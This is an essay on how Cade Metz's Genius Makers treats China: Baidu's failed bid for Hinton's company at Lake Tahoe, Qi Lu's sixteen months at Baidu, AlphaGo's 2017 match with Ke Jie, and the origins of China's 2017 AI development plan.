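# China, Baidu and the international AI race in Cade Metz's Genius Makers

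## The book and the background to its account of China

*Genius Makers: The Mavericks Who Brought AI to Google, Facebook, and the World* is a history of deep learning, the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence, by the New York Times technology reporter Cade Metz. Dutton published it in the United States on 16 March 2021. Its main figures are a small group of researchers, most of them in North America or Britain, and the companies that hired them. China has a smaller part and appears mainly at three points. In 2012 the Chinese search company Baidu bid for a tiny Canadian start-up. In January 2017 Qi Lu, until recently a senior executive at Microsoft, joined Baidu. In May of that year, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, a Google-owned program beat the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go.

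Metz, a reporter and the son of an IBM engineer and programmer, majored in English at Duke while taking courses in computer science, according to a profile printed beside John Gilbey's review *Genius Makers* (2021) in Times Higher Education. He began as a researcher and fact-checker at PC Magazine, and later worked for the technology site The Register, Wired and then the San Francisco bureau of the New York Times. Hackford (2021), in *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI*, traces the idea for the book to Seoul in 2016, where Metz watched a Google program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Most of the events in the book, however, took place in California, Toronto and London.

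The book blogger Mal Warwick quotes Metz's note on his method, in which Metz says he interviewed more than four hundred people over eight years, for Wired and then the Times, and did more than a hundred further interviews for the book itself. Several reviewers shorten this to "400 interviews", which is too low because Metz was counting people, and he spoke to most of them more than once.

Metz explained how he got access to sources when Lukas Biewald interviewed him for Weights & Biases' *Cade Metz — The Stories Behind the Rise of AI*. If a company kept a researcher out of reach, he found somebody else with good stories, took those stories back to the researcher and asked what else there was. This works well for reconstructing a closed meeting if a reporter in San Francisco can keep going back to the people who were there. It is less effective for learning what happened in a Beijing boardroom,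 and even less so for a Chinese ministry.

Metz lists sixty-one "Players" in an appendix, and Warwick picks out seven as central. Only one of the seven, Andrew Ng, worked for a Chinese company, and the laboratory he managed for Baidu was in Silicon Valley. Qi Lu had also built his reputation at American companies before he went to Beijing. The China material is therefore likely to be strongest on events where one of Metz's Western contacts was present, and weakest on what Chinese managers and officials were thinking.

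### Where China comes in

Gilbey notes that Metz arranged the book more by theme than by date, so the China material is scattered. The table of contents listed by Barnes & Noble opens with a prologue, "The Man Who Didn't Sit Down", dated December 2012. It tells how Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor with a severe back problem, auctioned his company, with Baidu among the bidders. Qi Lu's story is in a later chapter, "Dreamland". Another chapter, "Hubris", covers the Wuzhen match and the part played there by Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company.

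Metz also covers the Chinese state's use of facial recognition. Seth Stern notes in *Machines that learn*, in The Christian Science Monitor, that Metz relies here on New York Times reporting about AI companies that worked with the government on technology to track the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

### Neural networks and the result of 2012

The three academics were worth tens of millions of dollars to a buyer because they knew how to build neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical system, loosely modelled on the brain, that learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Metz's first chapter opens with an early one, the Perceptron, which the Cornell researcher Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in Washington in July 1958. Rosenblatt fed a computer cards with a small square on either the left or the right. At first the machine could not tell them apart, but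 after another fifty cards it almost always could, without being given a rule for doing so.

Rosenblatt's next machine, the Mark I, read printed letters through four hundred light sensors, each covering one spot on the card. If a spot was usually black when the card showed an A, the machine gave that spot a high "weight", so it counted more in the final sum. The machine identified a new card as an A if most of the heavily weighted spots were black. A technician indicated whether the machine had got the letter right, and it adjusted the weights accordingly. The method was too crude to read handwriting. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT attacked the whole approach in a book, and for decades most of the field preferred systems built from explicit rules.

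Deep learning means using neural networks with many layers. The first layer receives a picture as a grid of numbers, and each later layer processes the results of the one before, so early layers come to respond to edges and later ones to things like ears or wheels. To train a network, researchers give it a labelled picture and compare its output with the label. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this with a million or more pictures.

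The procedure was decades old by 2012, but it had lacked examples and computing power. The Los Angeles Times review *AI’s humble beginnings and potentially sinister future* describes how the users of internet companies supplied huge amounts of data, and how chips designed for video games happened to suit the arithmetic.

The proof came in a contest called ImageNet, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained a deep network on about 1.2 million labelled pictures. The rules allowed five guesses per photograph. The Toronto network still missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, and the next best team missed it about 26 per cent of the time. The winning error rate had fallen by only two or three points the year before. (The Los Angeles Times reviewer credits the breakthrough of that year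 to Hinton and Yann LeCun, and to a paper about recognising cats. LeCun was a long-standing ally of Hinton's, but he was not on the Toronto team, and the cat paper came from Google.)

People who had spent their careers on other methods took it hard. In the review *Genius Makers*, muellerfreitag, who once co-founded a company with a former student of Hinton's, compares their shock to Chris Brockett's. Brockett, a linguist in Metz's book, had spent nearly seven years writing language rules by hand when, in the early 2000s, he saw that machine learning would make them useless. He had a panic attack, and his colleagues rushed him to hospital thinking it was his heart.

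The result also created a shortage of people who could make large neural networks work. The field had been a poor career choice for so long that very few people had any practice, and much of the skill had never been written down. Every big internet company had products that the method might improve, such as photo search, speech recognition and translation. In his Financial Times review, *Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, John Thornhill counts Baidu among the companies that scrambled for the top researchers, whose pay came to rival that of star American football players. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, with no other staff, and Google bought it for $44 million.

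### Baidu, Google and the game of Go

Robin Li and Eric Xu founded Baidu in Beijing in 2000, and by 2012 it ran the dominant search engine in China, helped by Google's departure from the mainland. Google had opened a Chinese search site in 2006 and agreed to censor the results. In January 2010 its chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced that hackers had stolen some of the company's intellectual property in an attack originating in China, and had also targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. He wrote that Google would stop censoring results, even if that meant closing the site. In March the company began sending its mainland visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong, and the Chinese authorities then restricted access to it.

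Baidu already led Google in Chinese search, and Google's withdrawal left Baidu without a serious foreign rival at home. The two companies made their money in much the same way, so Baidu was about as interested in deep learning as Google was. Some Google executives still hoped to return to the enormous Chinese market, and that hope is part of the background to the Wuzhen episode.

Google brought the work of DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to Wuzhen. Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy turned neuroscientist, had co-founded DeepMind to build a machine that could do anything a human brain can do. Google paid $650 million for the company, which had 50 employees and no revenue, according to Calum Chace in *Review of Genius Makers by Cade Metz*.

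DeepMind's showpiece was a program that played Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. The game comes from China, where people have played it for more than two thousand years. Chess programs had beaten the best humans by searching many moves ahead and scoring each position with a formula. But Go has far too many possible moves for that kind of search, and nobody had written a good formula for judging who was winning.

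DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, learned its own substitute for the formula. DeepMind first trained a neural network on some 30 million moves from human games until it could predict what an expert would play. The program then played millions of games against itself, which improved its choice of moves and trained a second network to estimate who was winning. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the first network to choose which moves to examine and the second to help judge the resulting positions.

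AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015, and Lee Sedol by four to one in Seoul the following March. Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world, was the obvious next opponent. The version that played him in Wuzhen was much stronger than the one in Seoul, and it ran on a single machine with four of Google's own chips.

### What reviewers made of the book

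Most reviewers liked *Genius Makers*, mainly for its portraits of people. Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, had interviewed at least four of Metz's "Players". He recognised them in the book and took this as a sign that the rest was probably accurate too. This is a better test than most reviewers could apply, but Metz could have described those people accurately and still be wrong about China. Craig S. Smith, in the Washington Post, also admired the portraits but warned that Metz leaves people out and overlooks some contributions.

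Chace criticized the book for not better explaining how the technology works and for not saying how far Metz himself thought AI had come. Metz left out his own view deliberately. "My aim is not to judge," he told Biewald, and readers came away with opposite ideas of where he stood. Kirkus Reviews' *Genius Makers*, a starred review, credits him with a convincing case that true AI is on the horizon. The Los Angeles Times reviewer was sure he sided with those who think machines as clever as people may never come, or not for a long time. Metz said such disagreement made him happy.

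Metz's reticence on that question is easy to defend, since nobody in 2021 knew the answer. His reticence about China is harder to defend, because whether one country is catching up with another is partly a matter of record. A reporter who repeats what worried executives believe without checking it against that record leaves out information he could have supplied.

Thornhill comes closest to this criticism. He acknowledges Metz's access and meticulous research but objects that some of the most contentious issues are "hardly explored to the depth they deserve". His examples, which do not include China, are the field's lack of diversity, the energy its models consume, and the ambition to build machines that surpass human intelligence, which he thinks Metz leaves largely unchallenged.

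None of the other reviewers assesses the China chapters either. The Kirkus review ends by repeating, without assessing, the book's account of a domestic AI industry worth more than $150 billion and a government treating the technology as "its own Apollo program". Stern mentions Baidu as a competitor of Google and notes China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. James Fallows (2021), in *Robotic futures*, an edited reprint of his New York Times review, mentions China once, describing its facial recognition system as a step towards the surveillance state. David Meyer, in *AI Evolution*, lists China's determination to be the supreme power in AI among the book's topics. Chace mentions Baidu only as a losing bidder, and Gilbey does not mention China.

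Kai-Fu Lee, who was unusually well placed to judge those chapters, endorsed the book. He ran Google's business in China until 2009 and later wrote *AI Superpowers*, about the rivalry between the United States and China. His two-sentence endorsement, printed in Random House's *Genius Makers* (2021), praises the personalities, the meetings and the breakthroughs.

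## Baidu's bid for Hinton's company and its hiring of Qi Lu

Baidu was the first company to make Geoffrey Hinton and his two students an offer. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, the excerpt from Metz's book that Wired printed on publication day, traces the offer to an email Hinton received in the autumn of 2012, a few days after he published his image-recognition paper (Metz, 2021). It came from Kai Yu, a Baidu researcher thirty years younger than Hinton, who had met him at a workshop in Canada. Yu, the son of an automobile engineer, had studied in Nanjing and Munich and then worked in a corporate laboratory in Silicon Valley.

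Yu was well placed to understand the paper's importance. In 2010 he had led the team that won the first ImageNet contest, as he recalls in *Horizon Robotics*, a podcast by Baillie Gifford, an investment firm that once held Baidu shares. His system relied on visual features that engineers had designed by hand. Two years later, Hinton's network learned its own features and made little more than half as many errors as Yu's.

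Decode (2021) gives more detail on Baidu's side in *AI教父Hinton差点成为中国打工人* (roughly, "AI's godfather nearly became a Chinese employee"), a Chinese article that the technology site PingWest published that same month. Yu had joined Baidu in April 2012 to run a new multimedia department. Baidu's chief scientist, William Chang, left in September, and the company began looking for a successor. In October Yu briefed Robin Li, the chief executive, on deep learning and recommended Hinton. Li told Tang Hesong, the vice president for strategic investment, to approach Hinton.

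Tang offered the three of them $12 million. Metz says this was for "just a few years of work", and Decode gives the term as three years. Split evenly, the offer would have come to about $1.3 million per person per year, a very high salary for a graduate student in 2012.

Hinton came close to accepting. But other companies were also calling his office, so he asked Baidu whether he could look for other offers first, and Baidu agreed. Metz does not explain why. Perhaps Tang thought a refusal would lose Hinton altogether, but agreeing hurt Baidu by letting other companies bid against it.

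Hinton's students urged him on, and the three realised that a technology company would pay far more to buy a business than to hire three academics. So Hinton founded DNNresearch and asked a Toronto lawyer how to get the best price for it. The lawyer suggested either a professional negotiator, who might annoy the buyers, or an auction. Hinton was still cheerful about the difference in price in December 2025, when he and Google's Jeff Dean discussed the auction before an audience, in a conversation moderated by Jacobs (*Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, 2025). TeamDay's summary of the event, *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, quotes him comparing acquisition money with salary money: "one's 10 times bigger than the other."

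### The auction at Lake Tahoe

Hinton held the auction in December 2012, during the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), which met in two casino hotels at Lake Tahoe. He ran it by email from room 731 at Harrah's. Because of his bad back, he put his laptop on an upturned bin on top of a table and typed standing up.

Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid for Hinton's company. DeepMind was then a two-year-old independent start-up that hardly anyone had heard of. Hinton did not tell any bidder who the others were. Microsoft guessed that Google was one of them and complained about having to send its bids through Gmail. Google could in principle read the messages, but Hinton decided that it probably wouldn't.

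Each day Hinton set a time for bidding to start. After each bid, the other companies had one hour from the email's timestamp to raise the price by at least $1 million. If nobody did, the last bidder won. The bidders soon learned to wait until a minute or two before the deadline, so each increase took nearly the full hour. Late in the auction, Hinton cut the hour to thirty minutes.

DeepMind dropped out first because it was bidding its own shares against much larger companies' cash. Microsoft left as the price climbed towards $20 million, then came back. At about $22 million, Hinton paused the auction to talk to one of the bidders (Metz does not say which), and half an hour later Microsoft left for good. Yu placed Baidu's bids himself until the price reached $24 million, when an executive in Beijing took over.

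Yu was still in the hotel and kept visiting room 731, hoping to learn how things stood. Hinton feared that the dry mountain air would make him ill, so he had built a sort of tent out of wet towels and an ironing board. He didn't want anyone from the industry to see it, so his students took it apart before each visit. Yu once left his backpack behind, and the three academics wondered whether they could find out from its contents how much Baidu was willing to bid, but they decided not to look.

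The price passed $25 million, $30 million and $35 million, then rose a million at a time from $40 million. It reached $44 million shortly before midnight, and Hinton suspended the bidding so that he could sleep. Overnight he decided to sell to Google. The next day he emailed the bidders that the restart would be late, and about an hour later he emailed again to say that the auction was over. When he told Google's people that he was stopping at $44 million, they thought he was joking.

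So Baidu did not lose because it ran out of money. Decode goes further and calls Baidu the highest bidder in a subheading, but neither that article nor Metz's excerpt identifies who bid the $44 million. Baidu's last bid was almost certainly $43 million or $44 million, more than three and a half times its original offer. Only two bidders remained, the price was rising in steps of a million dollars, and neither company had any reason to outbid itself. How much higher Baidu would have gone is unknown.

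A higher bid probably would not have helped either. Hinton cared more about finding the right home for his research than about getting a few million more, and he later admitted that he had wanted Google to win all along. He could not fly on commercial airlines because they made him sit for take-off and landing, and Yu had guessed from the start that he would end up at an American company. Baidu's continued bidding mostly raised the price Google paid.

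The companies kept the bidding quiet for years. In 2017 Hinton would say only that he had signed confidentiality contracts with Microsoft, Baidu and Google, and he did not mention DeepMind. Metz was the first to name all four. He describes room 731 vividly and gives both Yu's and Hinton's thoughts, but he does not name or quote the executive who took over in Beijing.

### When Baidu's leaders became convinced

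Yu flew home content. According to Metz, he believed that pushing their American rivals so hard had helped his superiors see how much deep learning would matter. This is plausible, since an executive who doubts a researcher's enthusiasm may well pay attention when Google offers more than $40 million for three people and no product.

Yu himself, however, later gave an earlier date for the conversion. In the Baillie Gifford podcast, he says that about six months after he joined Baidu, he showed Robin Li a set of demonstrations that his team had built with deep learning. Li was so impressed that he emailed the whole company. He called deep learning a revolutionary technology, said that every technical team and product manager should learn it, and told them to talk to Yu.

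Six months after April 2012 is October, two months before the auction. Yu was speaking more than a decade later and the date may be off by a few months, but other evidence supports his account. In *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL*, a description of its work for the 2013 NIPS conference, Baidu dates its successful deep learning products from July 2012. Decode reports that Baidu began buying graphics chips on a large scale that year to train its networks. Li also approved a $12 million offer before seeing anyone else's bid.

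Li was probably already persuaded when the auction began, and the auction changed his idea of the price. Other executives may have needed more convincing, and Metz's version would fit them better than it fits Li.

### What Baidu built instead

In 2013 Baidu expanded Yu's department into the Institute of Deep Learning, with offices in Beijing and Silicon Valley. Yu calls it the first deep learning laboratory in China. Baidu used the institute's networks for voice search, image search, translation and ranking search results. The networks also predicted which advertisements a user would click on. Baidu depended on advertising revenue, so this application probably paid for the others.

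The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that the Californian office began with a couple of people whose main job was recruiting, and grew to 28 people after Li took personal charge of the institute. Its staff included Xu Wei from Facebook and Ren Wu from the chipmaker AMD. Meanwhile, Wang Jing, a senior vice president who had spent years at Silicon Valley companies, was searching worldwide for someone famous to lead the research.

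In May 2014 he got Andrew Ng. Ng was a Stanford professor who had helped start Google's main neural network project, Google Brain, and had co-founded the online teaching company Coursera. Yu had urged him to come, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014). He became Baidu's chief scientist, reporting to Wang, and ran a new laboratory in Sunnyvale, California. For Huanqiu this completed a set: Google had Hinton, Facebook had Yann LeCun, and now Baidu had Ng. (The same article repeats Li's statement that the company's "Baidu Brain" project had reached the intelligence of a child of two or three, which should not be taken as a measurement.)

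The Sunnyvale laboratory's best-known result was in speech recognition. Older systems passed a recording through a chain of separate parts. One matched the recording to the basic sounds of a language, another looked those sounds up in a pronunciation dictionary, and a third estimated which sequence of words was likely. Specialists had to build and adjust much of this for each language. Ng's group trained one large network to turn sound directly into written characters, using thousands of hours of transcribed speech. In a 2015 paper, the group showed that nearly the same design could learn both English and Mandarin. Its first author, Dario Amodei, soon left for Google and later co-founded Anthropic.

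The same year, the organisers of ImageNet, the test that had made Hinton's name, barred Baidu from the contest for a year. Baidu had announced that it had beaten Google's score. Each team was allowed to try its system on the hidden test pictures twice a week, but a group under Ren Wu had used about thirty accounts to do so some two hundred times. A team that tests so often can keep whatever changes happen to suit those pictures, so its score no longer shows how well the system would handle new ones. Baidu dismissed Wu. The Conversation's *AI ‘cheating’ scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* records how much anger the episode caused among researchers.

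Yu left Baidu in June 2015. He had started its self-driving car project two years earlier, and the test cars carried so much computing equipment in the boot that they had to stop and cool down after half an hour on the road. He wanted to design a chip for self-driving, but Baidu's executives saw the company as a software business and hardware as a slow way to earn money. So Yu founded Horizon Robotics to make both the chips and the operating systems for artificial intelligence (Ma and Ouynag, 2016, *Ex Baidu deep learning chief sees future in AI*, China Daily).

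### Qi Lu leaves Microsoft

Qi Lu, a different sort of recruit, had a doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon, but by 2016 he had spent years managing very large groups of engineers, first at Yahoo and from 2009 at Microsoft. At Microsoft he rose to executive vice president, in charge of Office, the Bing search engine and Skype.

Microsoft announced Lu's departure on 29 September 2016. He left because of a bicycle injury, as he explains in a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator (2017). Bill Buxton, a colleague at Microsoft, had suggested that he learn to ride a "backwards brain bike", whose front wheel turns left when the rider turns the handlebars right. Lu says that an adult who already knows how to cycle needs about eight months of daily practice to learn this, and afterwards can no longer ride a normal bicycle. He fell and broke his left hip, and when he needed a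 second operation he decided that his job was too important to leave unattended.

Lu had been riding the backwards bicycle to feel for himself how hard it was to unlearn something, and to make a point about companies. The work of the Harvard professor Rebecca Henderson had convinced him that large organisations fail when the world changes because their old habits work like muscle memory. He says Microsoft tried everything to succeed on mobile phones, including buying Nokia's phone business, but its engineers still produced scaled-down PC software.

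In the interview, Lu complains about phones and describes no quarrel with Microsoft over deep learning. Microsoft was not neglecting artificial intelligence either. On the day it announced his departure, it formed a new AI and research group of about 5,000 people.

Baidu appointed Lu group president and chief operating officer in January 2017. Lu told Y Combinator that he went because he thought AI was the next great wave of technology and that China had a structural advantage in it, mainly in data. He also said that Baidu, "the Google of China", had the engineers to use that advantage, and that he had known Robin Li for almost twenty years and trusted him.

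Lu describes leaving Microsoft and joining Baidu as two separate decisions. He says he left Microsoft "purely for personal reasons" and only then chose Baidu. He left on such good terms that, while running Baidu's operations, he still personally advised Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates. It is hard to describe his move as a Chinese company raiding an American one.

### Sixteen months in Beijing

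Lu says Baidu's engineers, like Microsoft's, were strong in algorithms and large-scale computing but weak at understanding what users wanted. He set out to change that, and he concentrated the company on two AI products. Apollo was a set of self-driving software that Baidu gave away to carmakers. DuerOS was a voice assistant, and in August 2017 Lu said in Wired's *How Baidu Will Win China’s AI Race—and, Maybe, the World’s* that it was "so far ahead of anybody else". His evidence was that it had more than a hundred kinds of conversational skills in China, which doesn't show that it worked better than Amazon's Alexa.

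He was more cautious about research. When Y Combinator asked him whether China would catch up, he said that the most original work, such as DeepMind's or OpenAI's, was unlikely to happen there in the next few years, though he hoped it would in five to ten. He thought the gap was closing, largely because Chinese researchers were training at places like Stanford and Princeton and then going home.

Some of Baidu's own researchers were leaving. Ng announced his resignation in March 2017, two months after Lu arrived, and Wang Jing left at about the same time to start a self-driving company. On 18 May 2018 Baidu announced that Lu would give up his executive posts in July but remain vice chairman of the board. Lu said that for personal and family reasons he could no longer work full-time in China. Baidu's shares, which had risen by more than half since his appointment, fell by nearly a tenth that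 day. Investors evidently thought that much of Baidu's recovery depended on him. In July 2019 Fortune (2019) reported that a "parade of departures by top scientists" had hurt Baidu's reputation.

Lu joined Baidu in 2017 and left after sixteen months. One executive's stay can't establish whether AI talent was moving from the United States to China. Lu was also a manager, so his move is weak evidence of where the best researchers wanted to work. Baidu's other prominent recruits of the period provide a slightly better test.

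| Recruit | Came from | Work at Baidu | Stayed | Went on to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai Yu | NEC's laboratory in Silicon Valley | Head of deep learning, Beijing | April 2012 to June 2015 | Horizon Robotics, China |
| Andrew Ng | Stanford and Coursera | Chief scientist, mainly in California | May 2014 to spring 2017 | His own companies, California |
| Zhang Yaqin | Microsoft in China | President, Beijing | September 2014 to October 2019 | Tsinghua University, Beijing |
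| Qi Lu | Microsoft in the United States | Chief operating officer, Beijing | January 2017 to mid-2018 | Y Combinator's China branch |

Ng did not move to China when Baidu hired him, since the company had built its laboratory where he already lived. Zhang was already in China, where he had run Microsoft's research and business operations, according to MIT Technology Review. Of the four, only Yu and Lu moved from America to China to work for Baidu.

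Both of them soon left the company, and both went on working in China. In August 2018, three months after Baidu announced his exit, Lu agreed to set up Y Combinator's Chinese branch. When Y Combinator withdrew from the country the next year, he renamed the operation MiraclePlus and kept funding Chinese start-ups. Baidu had trouble keeping the people it recruited, but they did not necessarily leave China. Four careers at one company are too few to show whether enough others did the same to amount to a trend, which would require counts of researchers.

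## AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie and China's 2017 AI plan

While Qi Lu was settling in at Baidu, Google was looking for a way back into China. Its online services had been absent from the mainland since its 2010 dispute with the authorities, and Go gave it a friendly reason to return. DeepMind announced a five-day festival of Go and artificial intelligence in Wuzhen, an old canal town near Shanghai, with the China Go Association and the Chinese government as partners. The main event was a three-game match between AlphaGo and nineteen-year-old Ke Jie. Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017), a Reuters report, says that Chinese officials and Eric Schmidt attended the first game and describes Google as looking to "woo Beijing".

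Before the match, Ke Jie wrote in a letter, which Quartz quotes, that "the future belongs to AI". He lost the first game, on 23 May 2017, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The game was less close than the score suggests, because DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to win as often as possible, regardless of the margin, and the program regularly gave up points for a safer lead. Ke Jie resigned the second game on 25 May and the third on 27 May.

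Few people in China could watch the match. In a Wired article that June, *Google Is Already Late to China's AI Revolution*, Metz wrote that state television pulled out two days before the event and that all the online broadcasts stopped half an hour into the first game. Chinese news outlets still reported on the match but avoided the name Google, apparently on government instructions. The media researcher Gabriele de Seta quotes the order to websites, which banned video, photographs and text commentary.

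On 3 June, *中国人工智能研发让谷歌眼红* (2017), roughly "China's AI research makes Google envious", summarised Metz's article in the state-run China Daily. The summary keeps Metz's praise of Chinese companies and leaves out the cancelled broadcasts, but China Daily also printed the English original underneath, including what it said about the censorship.

### Schmidt's advice to Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba

Schmidt gave his speech on 24 May, the day between the first two games. He called deep learning the biggest technological change of his lifetime and then turned to Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, China's three largest internet companies. "All of them would be better off if they used TensorFlow," he said. Google had been giving away TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, for about eighteen months. Schmidt said the companies could use it to predict what people wanted to buy, target advertisements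 and decide whom to offer credit.

Metz pointed out that Baidu was already using neural networks to target its advertisements. By his count, more than 1,800 of its researchers and engineers worked on AI, and its Silicon Valley outpost had 200 people. Schmidt was recommending a toolkit to a competitor that had released its own free one, PaddlePaddle, the previous September.

Metz thought there was a commercial reason to promote TensorFlow in China. Google was about to rent out its new AI chips through its cloud computing service, and customers could use them only through TensorFlow. A Chinese company that built its systems in TensorFlow would therefore be more likely to become a customer. But Google's cloud was not available in China, and Baidu and Tencent were starting to sell machine learning tools through their own cloud services.

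The people Metz quoted against Schmidt were not neutral. Adam Coates, who called the idea of China as a mere copier "out of date", ran Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley. Chris Nicholson, who said that Google had misread China before and would do so again, headed Skymind, a San Francisco start-up that had just opened a Chinese subsidiary and promoted a rival to TensorFlow. Baidu's record since 2012 nevertheless shows that they were right about the company.

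Metz's larger claim, that China was "hardly far behind", has weaker support. He cited staff numbers, products in use and regular attendance at AI conferences. These show that Chinese companies had adopted deep learning on a large scale, but not that they were producing research as original as DeepMind's. Seven weeks later, the Chinese government itself said that the country was not doing so.

Metz returned to the speech in the "Hubris" chapter of *Genius Makers*. The chapter's subtitle is a remark, evidently Schmidt's, that he knew when he gave the speech that the Chinese were coming, though he showed little sign of it in Wuzhen. Metz also describes the government plan that followed, which he compares to the Apollo programme.

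### What the 2017 plan set out to do

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy, gives three sets of goals, each with a date.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
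| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The last figure for the core industry, a target for 2030, was worth about $150 billion at the time, the sum that reviewers of *Genius Makers* repeated. The target was very ambitious. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a study from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, cites a market research estimate that the industry's output was 10 billion yuan in 2016 and would reach about 15 billion in 2017. Even the 2020 target required output to grow tenfold in three years.

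The goal for 2030 may sound a little stronger in English than in Chinese. DigiChina translates *zhuyao* as "primary", but the word can also mean "major", and because Chinese has no articles, the plan could mean either "the" centre or "a" centre. The goal is still ambitious, since the same sentence calls for world-leading theory, technology and applications.

The plan also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lacked high-end chips, and had far fewer top researchers than it needed. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, listed the same weaknesses at a press briefing the next day (State Council Information Office, 2017). Asked what foreign companies could teach China, he answered that they would pay any price for the best people. Baidu had already seen this at Lake Tahoe, when it bid against Google for Geoffrey Hinton's company.

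### How the match got the credit

The plan was published 54 days after the last game in Wuzhen, which helps explain why people connected the two. The connection goes back to Paul Mozur's New York Times article *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*, which came out on the same day as the plan. Mozur had spoken to two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. Both said that Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 had profoundly affected Chinese politicians. Mozur then described the match against Ke Jie and added that, according to the professors, "the event" had been a sort of Sputnik moment that opened the way for new money. The comparison is with the Soviet satellite of 1957, which shocked the United States into a national effort in science.

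It isn't clear which event he meant. The sentence comes right after the one about Wuzhen, but the professors' stronger words were about Seoul. Other writers interpreted it differently. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) combined the two matches into one "Go debacle". An article that CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, reposted in August also credited both matches, and said the professors had helped shape the plan, not just advised on it. Ding and a later article from the Council on Foreign Relations dated the Sputnik moment to 2016.

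Kai-Fu Lee did the most to link the Sputnik comparison to the match in Wuzhen. He opens *AI Superpowers* with Ke Jie slumped in his chair, rubbing his temples, and presents AlphaGo's victories as China's Sputnik moment. When the Asia Society published the passage, its introduction said the match had "catalyzed Beijing's feverish rush" to catch up with America. Lee himself is more careful, saying that the earlier match, against Lee Sedol, drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers and plunged the country into an AI fever overnight, but that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik.

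A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center gives the most dramatic version. Citing Lee's book, it traces China's AI effort to President Xi Jinping, saying he reacted to the Go champion's loss by declaring that China must lead in AI and setting the targets for 2020 and 2025. Xi did take an interest in AI, and Li Meng told reporters that Xi had issued instructions on it several times. But Li named a starting point for the plan that came before the Wuzhen match.

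### When the drafting began

According to Li, a group of senior academicians led by Xu Kuangdi, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed a major national AI programme in July 2016. The leadership quickly accepted the proposal and decided to draw up a plan. The science ministry, the state planning commission and the Academy of Engineering drafted it with the help of several hundred experts. The Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, approved it before publication.

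A notice from the time supports this official account, which was given after the fact and might have adjusted the dates. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) reports a meeting on 1 September 2016 to found the expert committee for a project called "AI 2.0". The science ministry had commissioned the Academy of Engineering to prepare a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. So the work began between July and the start of September 2016, already with 2030 as its target date, at least eight months before Ke Jie played AlphaGo.

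The idea was older still. On 9 March 2016, the day Lee Sedol lost his first game in Seoul, reporters from a state science newspaper asked delegates at China's annual political meetings about the game. In *围棋人机大战* ("The human–machine Go battle"), Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2016) quote Pan Yunhe, an AI researcher and former vice-president of the Academy of Engineering, as saying that the academy was already launching an AI 2.0 plan to seize the technological high ground. The academy must have conceived the plan before that day, though AlphaGo could still have influenced it, since DeepMind had announced its victory over Fan Hui in January. The same article notes that the draft of the next national Five-Year Plan already named AI as a new source of growth.

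Earlier policy had treated AI as part of a broader campaign. In 2015 the State Council included it as one topic in guidance on "Internet Plus", which aimed to bring the internet into traditional industries. *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, shows that officials wrote the 2016 AI programme to carry out that guidance. China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) lists the four agencies behind the programme, including the science ministry and the internet regulator.

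| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | State Council includes AI in its "Internet Plus" guidance | CSET |
| 9 March 2016 | Lee Sedol loses his first game; Pan says an AI 2.0 plan is under way | Gao and colleagues |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year AI programme | China Daily |
| July 2016 | Academicians propose a national programme; leaders order a plan | State Council Information Office |
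| 1 September 2016 | Expert committee for AI 2.0 meets | Fudan University |
| February 2017 | AI 2.0 becomes a national "megaproject" | Ding |
| February 2017 | Planning commission backs a deep learning laboratory under Baidu | Quartz |
| March 2017 | Premier names AI in the government's annual work report for the first time | Ding |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie in Wuzhen | Fortune; China Daily |
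| 8 July 2017 | State Council completes the plan | DigiChina |
| 20 July 2017 | State Council publishes the plan | DigiChina |

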